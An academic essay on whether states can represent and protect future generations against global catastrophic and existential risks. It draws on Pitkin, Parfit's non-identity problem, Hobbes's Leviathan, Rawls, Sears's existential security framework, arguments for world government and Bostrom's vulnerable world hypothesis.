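# Whether States Can Represent Future Generations in Managing Global Catastrophic Risk

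## The question and the ideas it rests on

Governments exist mainly to look after people who are alive, but the worst effects of their decisions about weapons, viruses, power stations and the climate would fall on people not yet born. Political theorists disagree about whether a state can act on behalf of these future generations, and about how much it should do for them when a danger threatens humanity's survival.

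Suppose, for illustration, that a worldwide disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening in any given year, and that a government can pay now for a programme that would permanently halve that chance. After fifty years, when most of today's voters will be dead, the chance that the disaster has happened is about 5 percent without the programme and 2.5 percent with it. After five hundred years, it is about 39 percent without the programme and 22 percent with it. Today's voters pay for the programme and get some of the benefit, but most of the benefit goes to people who do not yet exist and so cannot vote or pay tax.

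Whether the government should pay depends on three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether a state can protect later people, which depends on whether the programme works and whether the next government will keep it running. The second is whether a state can represent them, so that a minister who claims to act for the people of the 2400s can mean it literally. The third is whether the state owes them protection or the programme is a kindness that voters may refuse.

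A state can protect future people, or owe them a duty, without representing them. A city that raises its sea wall to save today's harbour also protects people living two hundred years from now, but it doesn't represent them. Similarly, a driver owes care to a stranger at a crossing without representing her. An official might also speak up for future generations at every budget without changing how any money is spent.

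### Catastrophe and extinction

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or seriously harms people on a worldwide scale. Existential risk is the gravest kind, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it similarly in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential.

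American law defines existential risk more narrowly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, defines it as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow would leave people alive, so it could count as existential under Bostrom's definition but not under the Act's. The Act's examples of threats are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, covers much the same threats, with artificial intelligence as the emerging technology.

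Bostrom called a global disaster "endurable" if humanity could eventually recover from it, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. His examples were a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years. The distinction matters because the suffering from a recoverable disaster eventually ends, and survivors can rebuild and change whatever rules failed, whereas a permanent loss affects everyone who comes afterwards. This is a particular problem for governments, which learn much of what they know about safety from accidents. They write fire codes after fires, for example, but they cannot learn this way how to prevent a disaster that can happen only once.

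*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the line puts genocide in a lower class by definition, because genocide destroys one people while the rest of humanity survives. Bostrom partly anticipated this when he noted that such a Reich could be terminal for the groups it persecuted, but the objection still matters for funding. A treasury that funds protection against dangers in order of their permanence will give mass suffering a lower priority, and the people who suffer may reasonably ask who agreed to that ranking.

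How far ahead a state looks also matters. The 2022 Act requires a report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. According to *Report Required*, PolicyRisk's summary of the provision, the report's risk estimates cover the next thirty years. That is long by the standards of a budget, but it includes only about 3 of the 39 percentage points in the example above.

### Three senses of representation

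Most discussions of political representation start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. Pitkin distinguished several meanings of "representation", three of which have very different implications for the unborn.

On one account, representation depends only on authorisation. If you sign a form that lets your sister sell your flat, she represents you in the sale, even if she gets a bad price.

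The question also rests on the idea of accountability. The treasurer of a tenants' association, for example, has to show the books every spring, and tenants who dislike what they see can vote him out. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge points out that accountability covers two separate things, giving an account and facing a penalty, and that the penalty often works less well than people hope.

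Another kind of representation, which Pitkin called substantive, means acting in someone's interests. For example, a court may appoint a lawyer for a two-year-old in a custody case. The child did not choose the lawyer, cannot dismiss them, and does not know what a lawyer is. The lawyer can still represent the child well or badly, judged by how the child fares.

People not yet born cannot authorise anyone to speak for them, so whoever does is a proxy representative, appointed by living people. Future people also cannot penalise the ministers, who will be dead. A cabinet can give them a limited account by publishing its reasons for them to read. Mansbridge gives the written opinions of the U.S. Supreme Court as an example of this one-way accounting. But later readers cannot question the cabinet in time for its answers to make a difference.

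A proxy can speak with fair confidence about future people's basic interests, such as not dying in a plague, but with much less about their tastes, such as which forests or parliaments they would like to inherit. Nobody knows who will be alive in 2400, but those people will have bodies and will need food and clean water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* argues that a claim to subsistence rests on being human, and that one can respect it without knowing who the person is. The same entry allows that later people may want fundamentally different things from people now.

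There is a similar split over what the state owes. Under the Will Theory of rights, a person has a right only if she can exercise it, by demanding that others comply or by releasing them from their duty. Future people can do neither to us, so they have no claims of justice against us. The rival Interest Theory holds that a right protects an interest whether or not its holder can assert it, which is why a two-year-old can have rights. The philosopher Richard De George objected that future generations do not exist and so cannot now have anything, including rights. The usual answer is that they will have rights when they live, and present acts can damage the interests those rights protect. Someone who buries a drum of poison under a field that will be a playground in 2150 harms the children who play there, even if their grandparents are not yet born.

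### The non-identity problem

Those children raise a difficulty, however, because burying the drum may have affected which children exist. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, and even a short delay in conception would probably have produced somebody else. Almost any large policy therefore changes who is born by changing who meets whom and when. The European Commission found that more than a million babies may have resulted from Erasmus, the European student exchange programme. Most of them would very likely not exist if their parents had stayed at home.

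The British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose analysis made this problem central, illustrated it with a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. A community can conserve its natural resources or deplete them. If it depletes them, life will be slightly better for about two centuries and much worse after that. Suppose it depletes them, and a woman named Marta is born 250 years after the choice. The soil is poor and she is often hungry, but her life is worth living. Did the community harm her by depleting its resources?

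To show that it has, one would normally point to the better life Marta would have had under conservation, but she would not have existed. People would have taken other jobs, moved to other towns and conceived children at other moments, and after 250 years of such changes her parents would almost certainly never have been born. Someone else, better fed, would be living instead. The same holds for everyone else alive in her day. If a choice can be bad only by being bad for someone, then depletion was bad for none of these people, and the community did them no wrong. The same reasoning applies to any programme against a future disaster, because the programme will also change who is alive when the disaster comes.

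A few philosophers, including David Boonin, accept the conclusion, but most look for a faulty premise. Parfit rejected the idea that a bad choice must be bad for someone. On his view, a world of well-fed people is better than a world of hungry ones, whoever those people are. The simplest version of this view ranks worlds by their total wellbeing, so it can rank an enormous population of lives barely worth living above a smaller one that flourishes. Others still hold that a bad choice must be bad for someone, but they change the test of harm. On a threshold test, the community harms Marta if it leaves her below a decent minimum, regardless of how her life compares with any other.

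States have a further reason to act despite this problem. A town can build a school without knowing which children will attend it. The historian Katrina Forrester (2016), in *The problem of the future in postwar Anglo-American political philosophy*, makes a similar point about institutions, which outlast individuals and can deal with whatever population arises, though she grants that the problem remains. Together with a threshold test, that seems enough for much of what governments do about long-run danger, since they can try to keep the people of 2400 above the minimum without knowing who those people will be.

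Extinction is a harder case. It has victims in the people it kills, but nobody lives afterwards who could fall below a minimum standard. People who never exist cannot complain of it, because nobody has a right to come into existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice between generations notes that an account based only on the rights of future people may therefore give no reason to prefer a future full of people with excellent lives to a future with no people at all. A permanent tyranny, or a disaster that left survivors and their descendants in misery, would wrong future people, but extinction would leave no future people to wrong. Anyone who thinks extinction is the worst of these outcomes needs some other ground, perhaps the value of there being people at all or something that the living lose.

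### Hobbes, Rawls and the 1970s

Most of the vocabulary in the dispute over what a state should put first comes from two books. One is Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after years of civil war in England. Hobbes argued that without a common power to keep order, nobody is secure, and there is little or no farming, trade or learning. People therefore have reason to accept a sovereign, a person or assembly with final authority, because they are likely to be killed without one. Hobbes puts survival first because everything else depends on it, and theorists who borrow from him today apply that priority to dangers he never imagined.

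In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls worried instead that even a safe society could treat some of its members unfairly. He asked what terms people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. He also asked a version of this question about generations, and proposed a rule for how much each must save for the next. That made him the first to give future people a systematic place in a theory of justice. But the purpose of that saving is to establish and maintain just institutions. Forrester describes Rawls as less concerned with survival than with stability, which helps explain why some people doubt that his theory is much use against a catastrophe.

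A state might find that the cheapest way to fund a programme to prevent a catastrophe is to close the hospitals in its poorest district. On a survival-first view, it may close them, because preventing the catastrophe takes priority over justice. On a justice-first view, the state owes future people protection as a matter of justice, but justice also limits how it may fund that protection, which is a reason not to place the burden on the poorest.

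Neither book is about human extinction. Concern for posterity is ancient, but Forrester traces the present way of thinking about it to arguments among British and American philosophers between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. Economists took up the subject earlier. In 1928 Frank Ramsey worked out how much a nation should save if it gave later people's welfare the same weight as its own. By the 1960s many economists thought this amount was too much to ask of the living, and they reduced it by using discount rates, which shrink a future cost by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. At 5 percent a year, a billion pounds' worth of damage two centuries from now counts for about £58,000 today.

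The environmental movement drew philosophers to the question. Nuclear war, the great fear since 1945, would be sudden, but overpopulation and the exhaustion of resources looked as if they might unfold slowly and do the most harm to people whom nobody then alive would meet. Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that morality concerns the effects of our acts on particular people, so adding to the population is in itself neither good nor bad. This freed utilitarians from an apparent duty to have children, but it also left them with little to say about why the human race should continue. Parfit's replies began to circulate after an Oxford seminar in 1971. Between 1975 and 1983 Brian Barry, another British philosopher, wrote about "sleepers", his term for acts whose main effects arrive long afterwards. He asked which harms to prevent, rather than how much to save, as Rawls had, and he thought the answer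 could not stop at one country's borders or at our grandchildren.

The philosophers found reasons to care about remote people that did not depend on God, nature or family feeling. Forrester thinks these reasons were so abstract that they moved hardly anyone, and she counts them, in part, as political failures. The philosophers also left a habit of asking what individuals owe to distant generations. They gave less attention to the state, which can tax, borrow and make war, and which usually outlives the people who run it.

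## The Hobbesian case: a state that outlives its subjects

Hobbes never set out to ask what living people owe to those of later centuries, so a Hobbesian case for protecting them has to draw on his arguments in *Leviathan* about why people need a government, how they make one, and why it must outlast its founders.

### From fear to a lasting state

Chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, starts from the claim that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. When two people want something they cannot share, each therefore has reason to fear the other and to strike first. Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting, just as foul weather means a run of bad days rather than a shower or two. He asks readers who find this too gloomy to consider that they lock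 their chests even at home, in a country with laws and officers.

In Hobbes's state of nature, industry fails because nobody can count on keeping what they produce. People can barely plan for next winter, so they will not build a sea wall for the next century. A state therefore helps future people even before it has any policy about them, by making it sensible to start work that takes decades to produce benefits.

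People escape this condition by making a covenant. In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes has each person tell every other, "I authorize and give up my right of governing myself" to this man or assembly, on condition that you do likewise. Each subject then counts as the author of whatever the sovereign does for the common peace. People want security for "all the time of their life", so an alliance for a single war would not be enough, since the allies would fight each other once they had won.

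That means their own lives. A founder aged thirty might want fifty more years of peace and not care what happens afterwards. Yet in chapter 19, *Of the Severall Kinds of Common-Wealth by Institution*, Hobbes writes that people set up a commonwealth for their "perpetuall, and not temporary security". One way to reconcile the two phrases is to notice that people are born and die at different times. When the founder is eighty, the state has subjects of twenty who want another sixty years of security from it, and by the time they are old, it will have new young subjects. If a state must give each of its subjects a lifetime of security, it can never end.

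Kings die, and in time so does every member of an assembly. Hobbes's remedy is a set of rules for succession, which he calls an "Artificiall Eternity of life". Without them, a king's subjects would return to war as soon as he died. Even an elected king must name a successor if nobody else has the power to choose one, because otherwise the people who trusted him would fall back into civil war. Hobbes adds that a democracy needs no such rule, since an assembly of the whole people can fail only if the people themselves fail. He doesn't discuss that exception further, but it is the one that matters for extinction, because rules of succession can't help once the people themselves are gone.

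In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes says that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. He also holds that a person's obligations arise only from his own acts, so the founders cannot bind their great-grandchildren by a promise. The great-grandchildren become subjects when they themselves submit, and their reason to submit is protection. The founders intend their state to be immortal, but it has to win the obedience of each new generation, and foreign war or civil discord can destroy it at any time.

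Chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, defines the sovereign's job as securing the safety of the people, by which Hobbes means more than survival. The job includes protecting the comforts people earn by lawful work and providing public support for those who cannot work, rather than leaving them to private charity. It also includes regular public teaching, because without it people would not know, a generation later, who held sovereign power. Hobbes compares making constitutions to building houses, which people did badly for a long time before they understood materials. He thought a constitution based on the right principles could last for ever unless an outside force destroyed it.

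Together these passages give a government a reason to look ahead. It has no set end date, and it will need the obedience of people not yet born, which it can get only if it can still protect them. A government that lets a danger grow until nobody can control it forfeits its successors' claim to rule. The living would also benefit from a government that thought this way. In the earlier example, a disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, and a programme halves that chance. Someone with eighty years left to live has about an 8 percent chance of seeing the disaster, and the programme cuts that to about 4 percent.

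The same chapters also limit the case that can be built on them. A Hobbesian sovereign cannot bind itself, since Hobbes treats a ruler who submits to the civil laws as a deserter from his office, and holds that a grant of liberty is void if it leaves the ruler unable to provide for the people's safety. So although the office continues, any particular programme lasts only while each successive sovereign wants it. Hobbes was also not concerned with humanity as a whole. He expected the poor to settle emptier countries as numbers grew, and wrote that when the whole world was too full, the last remedy was war, "which provideth for every man, by victory or death".

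### Wards, bridges and idols

So far the state protects later people but does not represent them. Whether it could depends on Hobbes's account of representation in chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. Hobbes defines a person as someone whose words or actions count either as his own or as those of another man or thing, "whether truly or by fiction". Someone who speaks for another is the actor, and the other is the author if he has given the actor authority. If you send an agent to buy a horse and he agrees a price within your instructions, you owe the money. If he also buys a carriage you never mentioned, you do not owe for it, because nobody is bound by a covenant of which he is not the author.

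Hobbes then turns to cases in which the one represented cannot be an author. Guardians act for children and the insane, an overseer for a bridge, and a master for a hospital. In the ancient world, officers of the state acted for the heathen gods, who held land and goods through them. In each case somebody else supplies the authority, and a civil state must already exist.

The unborn look most like children. For Hobbes, a child is not the author of what his guardian does, but once he has the use of reason, he becomes the author of any of those acts he judges reasonable. A woman born in 2150 could do the same with something a guardian did for her in 2030. However, a child's guardian gets his authority from someone who already has the right to govern that child, and nobody yet governs the woman of 2150. Her approval would also be slightly odd, because she would probably not exist if the guardian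 had acted differently. A more serious problem is that if a guardian of the future does the job so badly that humanity dies out, there will be no later generation to disown what he did.

A bridge cannot judge its overseer, so that difficulty does not arise. The bridge's owners or governors authorize the overseer to maintain it, and a state might likewise appoint someone to maintain what later people will need kept up, such as a seed bank or a buried store of nuclear waste. But the owners of a bridge want to cross it, and an overseer who neglects it answers to them. The living do not own their successors, and an overseer who answered only to the living might maintain the seed bank only as far as it suited the living.

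Among Hobbes's examples of representation, the idol is the closest fit for future generations. An idol "is nothing", he writes, yet officers could act for it because their authority came from the state. People who do not yet exist are nothing in much the same sense, although some of them will exist later. By Hobbes's rules, then, a state may appoint an officer to act for future generations and hold a fund in their name. The objection that they never authorised anyone doesn't defeat this, since the idol never did either.

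Such representation gives future generations little, however. If a state can also appoint a representative for Jupiter, having one is no evidence of having a claim. The sovereign would also set the terms, because Hobbes allows lesser representatives only for particular ends that the sovereign limits, and a later sovereign could abolish the office. Nor could the officer commit later people to anything. Hobbes says that a covenant made on feigned authority binds only the actor who made it. If the state authorised the officer, the covenant binds the state.

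### The state as a person

That last answer assumes that a covenant can bind the state. According to *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State* (1999), by the British historian of political thought Quentin Skinner, Hobbes built his whole theory of government on treating the state as a person in its own right. In everyday English, by contrast, "the state" usually means the government of the day, and a government that made a promise in 1950 is long gone. Skinner explains that Hobbes's view creates a puzzle, because Hobbes wrote both that the law is the will of the state and that the state has no capacity to do anything.

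Skinner's solution is that an action can belong to someone who did not perform it. He thinks Hobbes took the idea from Roman law, which held a shipowner to the dealings of the captain he had put in charge. The vocabulary came from the theatre. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream* the tinker Snout plays a wall, and everyone accepts that when he speaks, the wall is speaking. For Hobbes such an attribution is valid only if somebody has authorised the actor, but as Skinner points out, Hobbes does not say that the authority must come from the person or thing represented. So both the bridge and the state can be represented. The subjects authorise the sovereign, whose acts then count as the state's.

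This departed from the usage of the time. Skinner recounts in *The sovereign state* that English writers of the early seventeenth century mostly used "state" for a body of people. Defenders of absolute monarchy meant a people under a royal head, and held that without a king the people were a headless crowd. Their critics meant a people that held sovereignty itself. Hobbes denied that a multitude was one thing until it had a representative. He wrote in chapter 16 that the unity of the representative makes the multitude one person.

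Scholars have disagreed about what kind of person Hobbes's state is. Skinner called it "purely artificial" in the title of his 1999 paper. David Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, replied the following year that it is better described as a person by fiction, since it cannot act or take responsibility by itself and depends on real people who behave as if it could. Skinner also used the phrase "by Fiction" in *Hobbes and the Concept of the State* (2018). The dispute is partly about words, but Runciman's version makes it plainer that the state lasts only while people keep treating it as lasting.

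States keep commitments that outlast the people who made them, most visibly when they borrow money. Suppose a finance minister borrows a billion pounds in 2026, to be repaid in 2076. By then the minister is dead, and most taxpayers are people who were children or not yet born in 2026 and had no part in the covenant. The debt still binds because the debtor is the state, rather than the minister or the taxpayers of 2026. The state still exists, and it taxes its current subjects to pay. Treaties work the same way. A state that signs a permanent ban on a weapon binds governments whose members are not yet born.

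In *Leviathan on a Leash* (2020), Sean Fleming, also a political theorist, builds a general theory of state responsibility on this part of Hobbes and applies it to sovereign debt and reparations. He acknowledges that holding states to their past debts is uncomfortable. In an interview, *Why the Leviathan needs a leash*, he gives the example of corrupt leaders such as Mobutu, the ruler of Zaire, who borrow money, squander it and leave the public to repay it. This looks indefensible to anyone who thinks that people should answer only for their own actions. In his book, Fleming separates the question of whether a state is still the same one that incurred a debt from how its members should divide the liability. A Congolese taxpayer could therefore accept that the state still owes Mobutu's debts but object to her own share.

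The practice is biased against future generations because it is very good at passing burdens on to them. Someone who lends to the state in 2026 gets repaid because he, or whoever inherits the bond, can go to court or refuse to lend again. A child of 2076 whose river was poisoned in 2026 can sue the state when she grows up, if the law then allows it, but her own contemporaries will fund any compensation, and the people who saved money by poisoning the river will have paid nothing. A lasting state usefully gives later people someone to blame, but it gives the living no reason to behave better unless they already care what the state will owe.

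### Nothing to trade

Hobbes's people make peace because each can hurt the others and each gains from the others' restraint. People born in 2300 can neither hurt us nor help us. *Rawls and the future* (2011), a lecture in Tim Mulgan's book *Ethics for a Broken World*, illustrates the problem with a "time bomb", an act that benefits present people, makes no difference to the next few generations and devastates people in the distant future. One example is a cheap power station that leaks radiation after several centuries. If justice is whatever self-interested people would agree to, it is hard to see how any agreement could condemn the power station, since its victims are not there to bargain. Mulgan notes that some contract theorists accept this and hold that we may happen to care about distant people but owe them nothing.

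Suppose a safety programme takes 10 units from the earlier generation and gives it 4 units of extra safety, while the later generation gains 100. The table shows what each generation ends up with if the two never meet, and if they overlap long enough for the later one to give back 10, for instance as care in old age.

| Earlier generation's choice | Never meet: earlier | Never meet: later | Overlap and repay: earlier | Overlap and repay: later |
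|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pay for the programme | −6 | +100 | +4 | +90 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the two generations never meet, the earlier one loses 6 by paying, even though the two together would be 94 better off. Hobbes's sovereign exists to solve a different problem, in which two neighbours would both gain from a bargain but need someone to enforce it because they don't trust each other. Here enforcement achieves nothing, because the later generation has no way to give the earlier one anything, even if everyone is honest.

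The result depends on how much of the benefit reaches the living. If the programme gave the earlier generation 12 units instead of 4, that generation would carry it out from self-interest, and the later generation would get its 100 units without contributing. Many dangers are like this, including any pandemic or nuclear war that could come within a lifetime. The objection applies to time bombs, and to the part of any programme that takes more from the living than it returns to them.

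Hobbes's account of taxation adds to the difficulty. In chapter 30 he calls taxes the wages that people owe to those who hold the public sword in their defence. Rich and poor both owe them, since life is equally dear to both. This justifies taxing people for their own protection, but it does not easily justify a tax whose benefits all come after the people who paid it have died.

An obvious reply is that generations overlap. Cormack (2019) observes in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, a doctoral thesis at King's College London, that members of at least three generations are alive at any time, and that the young can repay the old by supporting them in retirement. In the right-hand columns of the table, any repayment of more than 6 and less than 100 leaves both sides better off, and a sovereign can enforce it through taxes and pensions. As Cormack says, the parties are not equals,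 because the exchange takes decades and each side has power over the other at some point. But Hobbes required only enough equality for each to need something from the other.

The reply also gives the living a reason to keep the state going indefinitely. If everyone knew it would collapse in 2100, people working in the 2090s could expect no pension, so they would have less reason to pay for their parents' pensions. Their parents, expecting this, would have less reason to do anything for them in the 2070s. The arrangement would start to fail long before the collapse, harming people who were never going to live to 2100.

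It is less certain that overlap can protect people further in the future. It might do so through a chain of sales, as with farmland. A farmer of sixty may look after soil that will matter in two hundred years because a buyer will pay more for it, expecting to sell in turn to someone who also cares about the soil. But a farmer can keep the farm until he gets his price, whereas nobody can withhold a safe climate or a world without a leaking waste store. Once the first generation has done the work, the second benefits whether or not it pays, and the third has even less reason to pay the second for work that neither of them did.

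A state could try to keep such a chain going by law, with each generation paying the one before for dangers removed. It would have to persuade people to pay for protection they will never use, on the promise that others will do the same for them. Carbon dioxide is a hard test. The oceans will absorb most of what people emit today within centuries, but Cormack notes that an appreciable amount will stay in the air for thousands of years. He calls justice between overlapping generations the "soft" problem and justice between generations that never meet the "hard" one, because the earlier generation shapes the later one's whole situation and can get no return in kind.

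People's affection for their own children might extend their concern further into the future than bargaining does. Hobbes relies on this affection in chapter 19. When a king dies without naming an heir, Hobbes presumes that the king would have preferred his own child, because people are inclined to advance their children over other people's. But he also presumes that people feel more affection for closer relatives, and kinship weakens quickly over the generations. A descendant ten generations from now, around the year 2300, will have up to 1,024 ancestors in the present generation, each of whom could leave her protection to the others. A state can solve that part of the problem by making them all contribute, but it cannot supply the affection. If a generation does not care, its descendants have no contractual grounds for complaint. In chapter 30, Hobbes even doubts that anyone would want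 to raise children who gave them no more in return than strangers do.

That leaves the state itself, which may still exist in 2300. Hobbes thought that the good of the sovereign and the good of the people could not be separated, because weak subjects make a weak sovereign. However, the state is a person by fiction, so only the people who act for it have desires. Hobbes admits that these people also have private interests and usually put them first when they conflict with the public interest. He thought a king's interests lay closest to the public's, since his wealth and security come from his subjects. A king whose granddaughter will reign may well look further ahead than a minister with four years in office. But Hobbes also allows a king to sell the succession to a foreigner, so even the granddaughter's succession is not guaranteed.

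A state's efforts to preserve itself can also endanger everyone else. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes kings standing like gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, and he thought this tolerable because it protected their subjects' industry. Nuclear weapons make such a standoff much less tolerable, so some theorists extend his argument to a world government.

Hobbes held that if a king left no instructions about a guardian for his infant heir, the job should go to whoever had the most interest in preserving the child's authority and the least to gain from his death. He wrote that handing the child to people who would profit from harming him is "not Tuition, but Trechery". The living profit from the leaking power station because they get the cheap electricity. They therefore fail Hobbes's test as guardians of the people of 2300, but any other guardian would have to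 get his authority from the living.

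## The case for making humanity's survival the object of security

In Hobbes's day, a king's army could usually protect the farms behind it from a rival's army. No army can do that against ballistic missiles, which cross an ocean in about half an hour, and soldiers are little use against a virus or a warming climate. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, adds that a large nuclear war might make humanity extinct. Some theorists conclude that security policy should aim at the survival of humanity rather than of each state.

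### Why national security falls short

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears, who died in 2023, did the most to develop this argument. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he holds that the available means of destruction determine which means of protection can work. Walls protected a town until cannon could knock them down. After that, people needed a state large enough to keep the cannon at a distance. On Sears's view, the nation state can no longer protect its people, just as the walled town no longer could. Governments still rely on military force and the balance of power, but people in every country depend for their lives on other countries' restraint.

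A government can pursue national security faithfully and still leave everyone in danger. Suppose two rival states have nuclear arsenals, and each year there is a 0.5 percent chance of a war that destroys them both. They could remove that danger by agreeing to disarm, but if one disarms and the other secretly keeps its bombs, the cheat has a 5 percent chance each year of conquering its rival. A government that cares only whether its own state survives will count conquest and nuclear war as equally bad, so it should keep its arsenal if it thinks the chance of being cheated is above one in ten.

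Now suppose that the government counts the nuclear war as more than ten times as bad as conquest, because of everyone else the war would kill. It should then disarm even if it is certain that the rival will cheat. Its beliefs are the same as before, and it has changed only whose survival it counts. Such a policy could be hard for a government to adopt, since few voters would support a minister who accepted probable conquest for the good of the species.

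### What Sears proposed

*Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) sets out a framework for security policy with humankind as its object. It covers threats that people create and that could, at the least, cause civilisation to collapse. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his work, lists nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial general intelligence among these threats. The framework excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes, though the American law of 2022 covers both.

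Sears compared his proposal with national security and with human security, which the United Nations Development Programme introduced in 1994. *Global Roadmap Towards Human Security* explains that human security aims to keep individuals safe, partly by giving them more say in decisions that affect them. The first two columns of the table below give the usual sense of each term, and the last gives the elements of Sears's framework.

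| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One state, with its territory and independence | Individual people | Humankind |
| Threats | Mainly other states and armed groups | Poverty, disease, violence, repression | Dangers of human origin that could end civilisation or the species |
| Actors | The state and its allies | States, international agencies, communities | States and global political institutions |
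| Means | Military force, deterrence, alliances | Development, rights, public participation | Comprehensive capabilities, mutual restraint, resilience |
| Time span | Often the length of a rivalry | Mostly the lives of people now alive | Several generations |

Mutual restraint would include weapons limits that each side accepts because the other does too. Resilience would include food stores and backup power supplies that help people get through a disaster that nobody prevented.

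Sears thought that both older approaches, national security and human security, had serious limitations, and that treating these dangers as matters of national security could make them worse. For example, a government that suspects a rival of breeding dangerous germs may start breeding its own, adding another laboratory that could leak. Human security looks easier to adapt. A disaster with a one in a thousand chance each year of killing all eight billion people would cause an average of eight million deaths a year, which should matter to any agency concerned with individuals. But an agency that counts only the living has no reason to consider future generations, and Sears's policy is meant to cover several of them.

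Making humankind the object of security also avoids the problem that extinction leaves no future people to wrong, because humankind already exists and can be lost. A state that tries to preserve it does not need to ask whether unborn people have a complaint, or which ones would. The drawback is that survival alone guarantees little about how people live, since humankind would still have survived if it were reduced to a few million miserable subjects of a single tyrant.

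The framework also doesn't give future generations a representative. Its actors are existing states and institutions, and none of them specifically represents people born in 2150. A government could adopt the whole framework, and so protect future people deliberately rather than as a side effect of protecting present ones, without anyone representing them.

### A sovereign for the whole world

Sears would keep nation states, but other theorists think that Hobbes's reasoning, applied to present dangers, leads to a single world government. Ploof (2023), in *Humanity's New Natural Condition*, argues this in an essay written as if by Hobbes in 2051. Her Hobbes keeps his three original causes of conflict (competition, distrust and pride) and adds a fourth, the damaged environment. Drought and failed harvests leave more people competing for less, so each has more reason to strike first. States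 used to keep peace at home while standing ready for war abroad, but now hungry migrants and wildfire smoke cross borders, bringing disorder with them.

The same danger gives people a stronger reason for peace. Faced with extinction, they realise that they are safe only if humanity lasts, so their fear for themselves becomes a fear for the species. That fear leads everyone in the world to make a covenant with everyone else and set up a sovereign strong enough to enforce it. Like Hobbes, Ploof allows this sovereign to take various forms, such as one person or a large assembly, but it must rule the whole world.

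The argument is weakest where it moves from each person's survival to humanity's. Humanity's survival is necessary for a person's own survival but does not guarantee it. A rich person who fears the collapse of the food supply may be safer buying a farm in a cool, remote country than signing a covenant with eight billion strangers. The argument also works only for dangers that people expect to face themselves. If warming would not threaten human survival until 2400, nobody who signs the covenant in 2051 does so to save their own life. The time bomb is therefore as serious a problem for this argument as for the original Hobbesian one.

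Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone fears for the species. He argues that, for Hobbes, a state has no value in itself. People set it up to protect them, so if a larger unit would protect them better, they have no reason to keep to the present borders. His examples are the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when nearby NATO countries sent money and weapons but not troops, and climate change, which states have failed to control even though the means are technically and economically available. He also considers Kant's alternative, a federation of republics, but it would have no power to coerce its members, and some critics think it would change little.

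Sætra grants that the argument is Hobbesian but not Hobbes's own. *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, notes that Hobbes never proposed a global sovereign and that some scholars have called this inconsistent. His position can be defended on his own terms, because anyone can kill a person who is asleep, whereas a state always has guards awake. Nuclear weapons weaken this argument, because they could destroy a state within hours however alert its guards are. But only nine states have them, so states are much less equal than the people in Hobbes's state of nature, and the strongest have the most to lose by submitting to a common power.

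States would also have to submit to a world sovereign in some order. Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words, so the sovereign would need more force than any member, and the members would have to give up theirs. Whoever disarms first risks being cheated. Conquest avoids this problem, and Hobbes accepted that many real commonwealths began that way, but a war to conquer the nuclear powers is close to the disaster the sovereign is supposed to prevent.

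Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, describes a disagreement on this point between Deudney and Campbell Craig, a scholar of international relations. Craig thinks that only a world state with a monopoly on the weapons of war would be enough. He wants the great powers to create one by compromise soon, because they could not do so after a nuclear war. Deudney proposes strict, verified arms control without a world state. He says states are far more likely to accept inspections and smaller arsenals than to give decisive military power to a central body. A world state would lower some existential risks but add the risk of a worldwide tyranny, which Deudney's proposal avoids. People can sometimes flee a tyrannical national government, and its neighbours may outlast it, but nobody could flee a world state. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could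 overthrow is itself an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Deudney and Craig mainly have in mind weapons that only states can build. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is about what happens if others can build them too. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but if physics had been different, someone might have been able to make one at home from ordinary supplies. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at policing individuals and at acting together.

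Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. In a world of eight billion, that is 8,000 people. If police stopped 99 percent of them, 80 would still attack, and even police who stopped 99.99 percent would probably miss somebody. This is why Bostrom considers a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would scan the recordings, and officers would step in when it flagged something suspicious.

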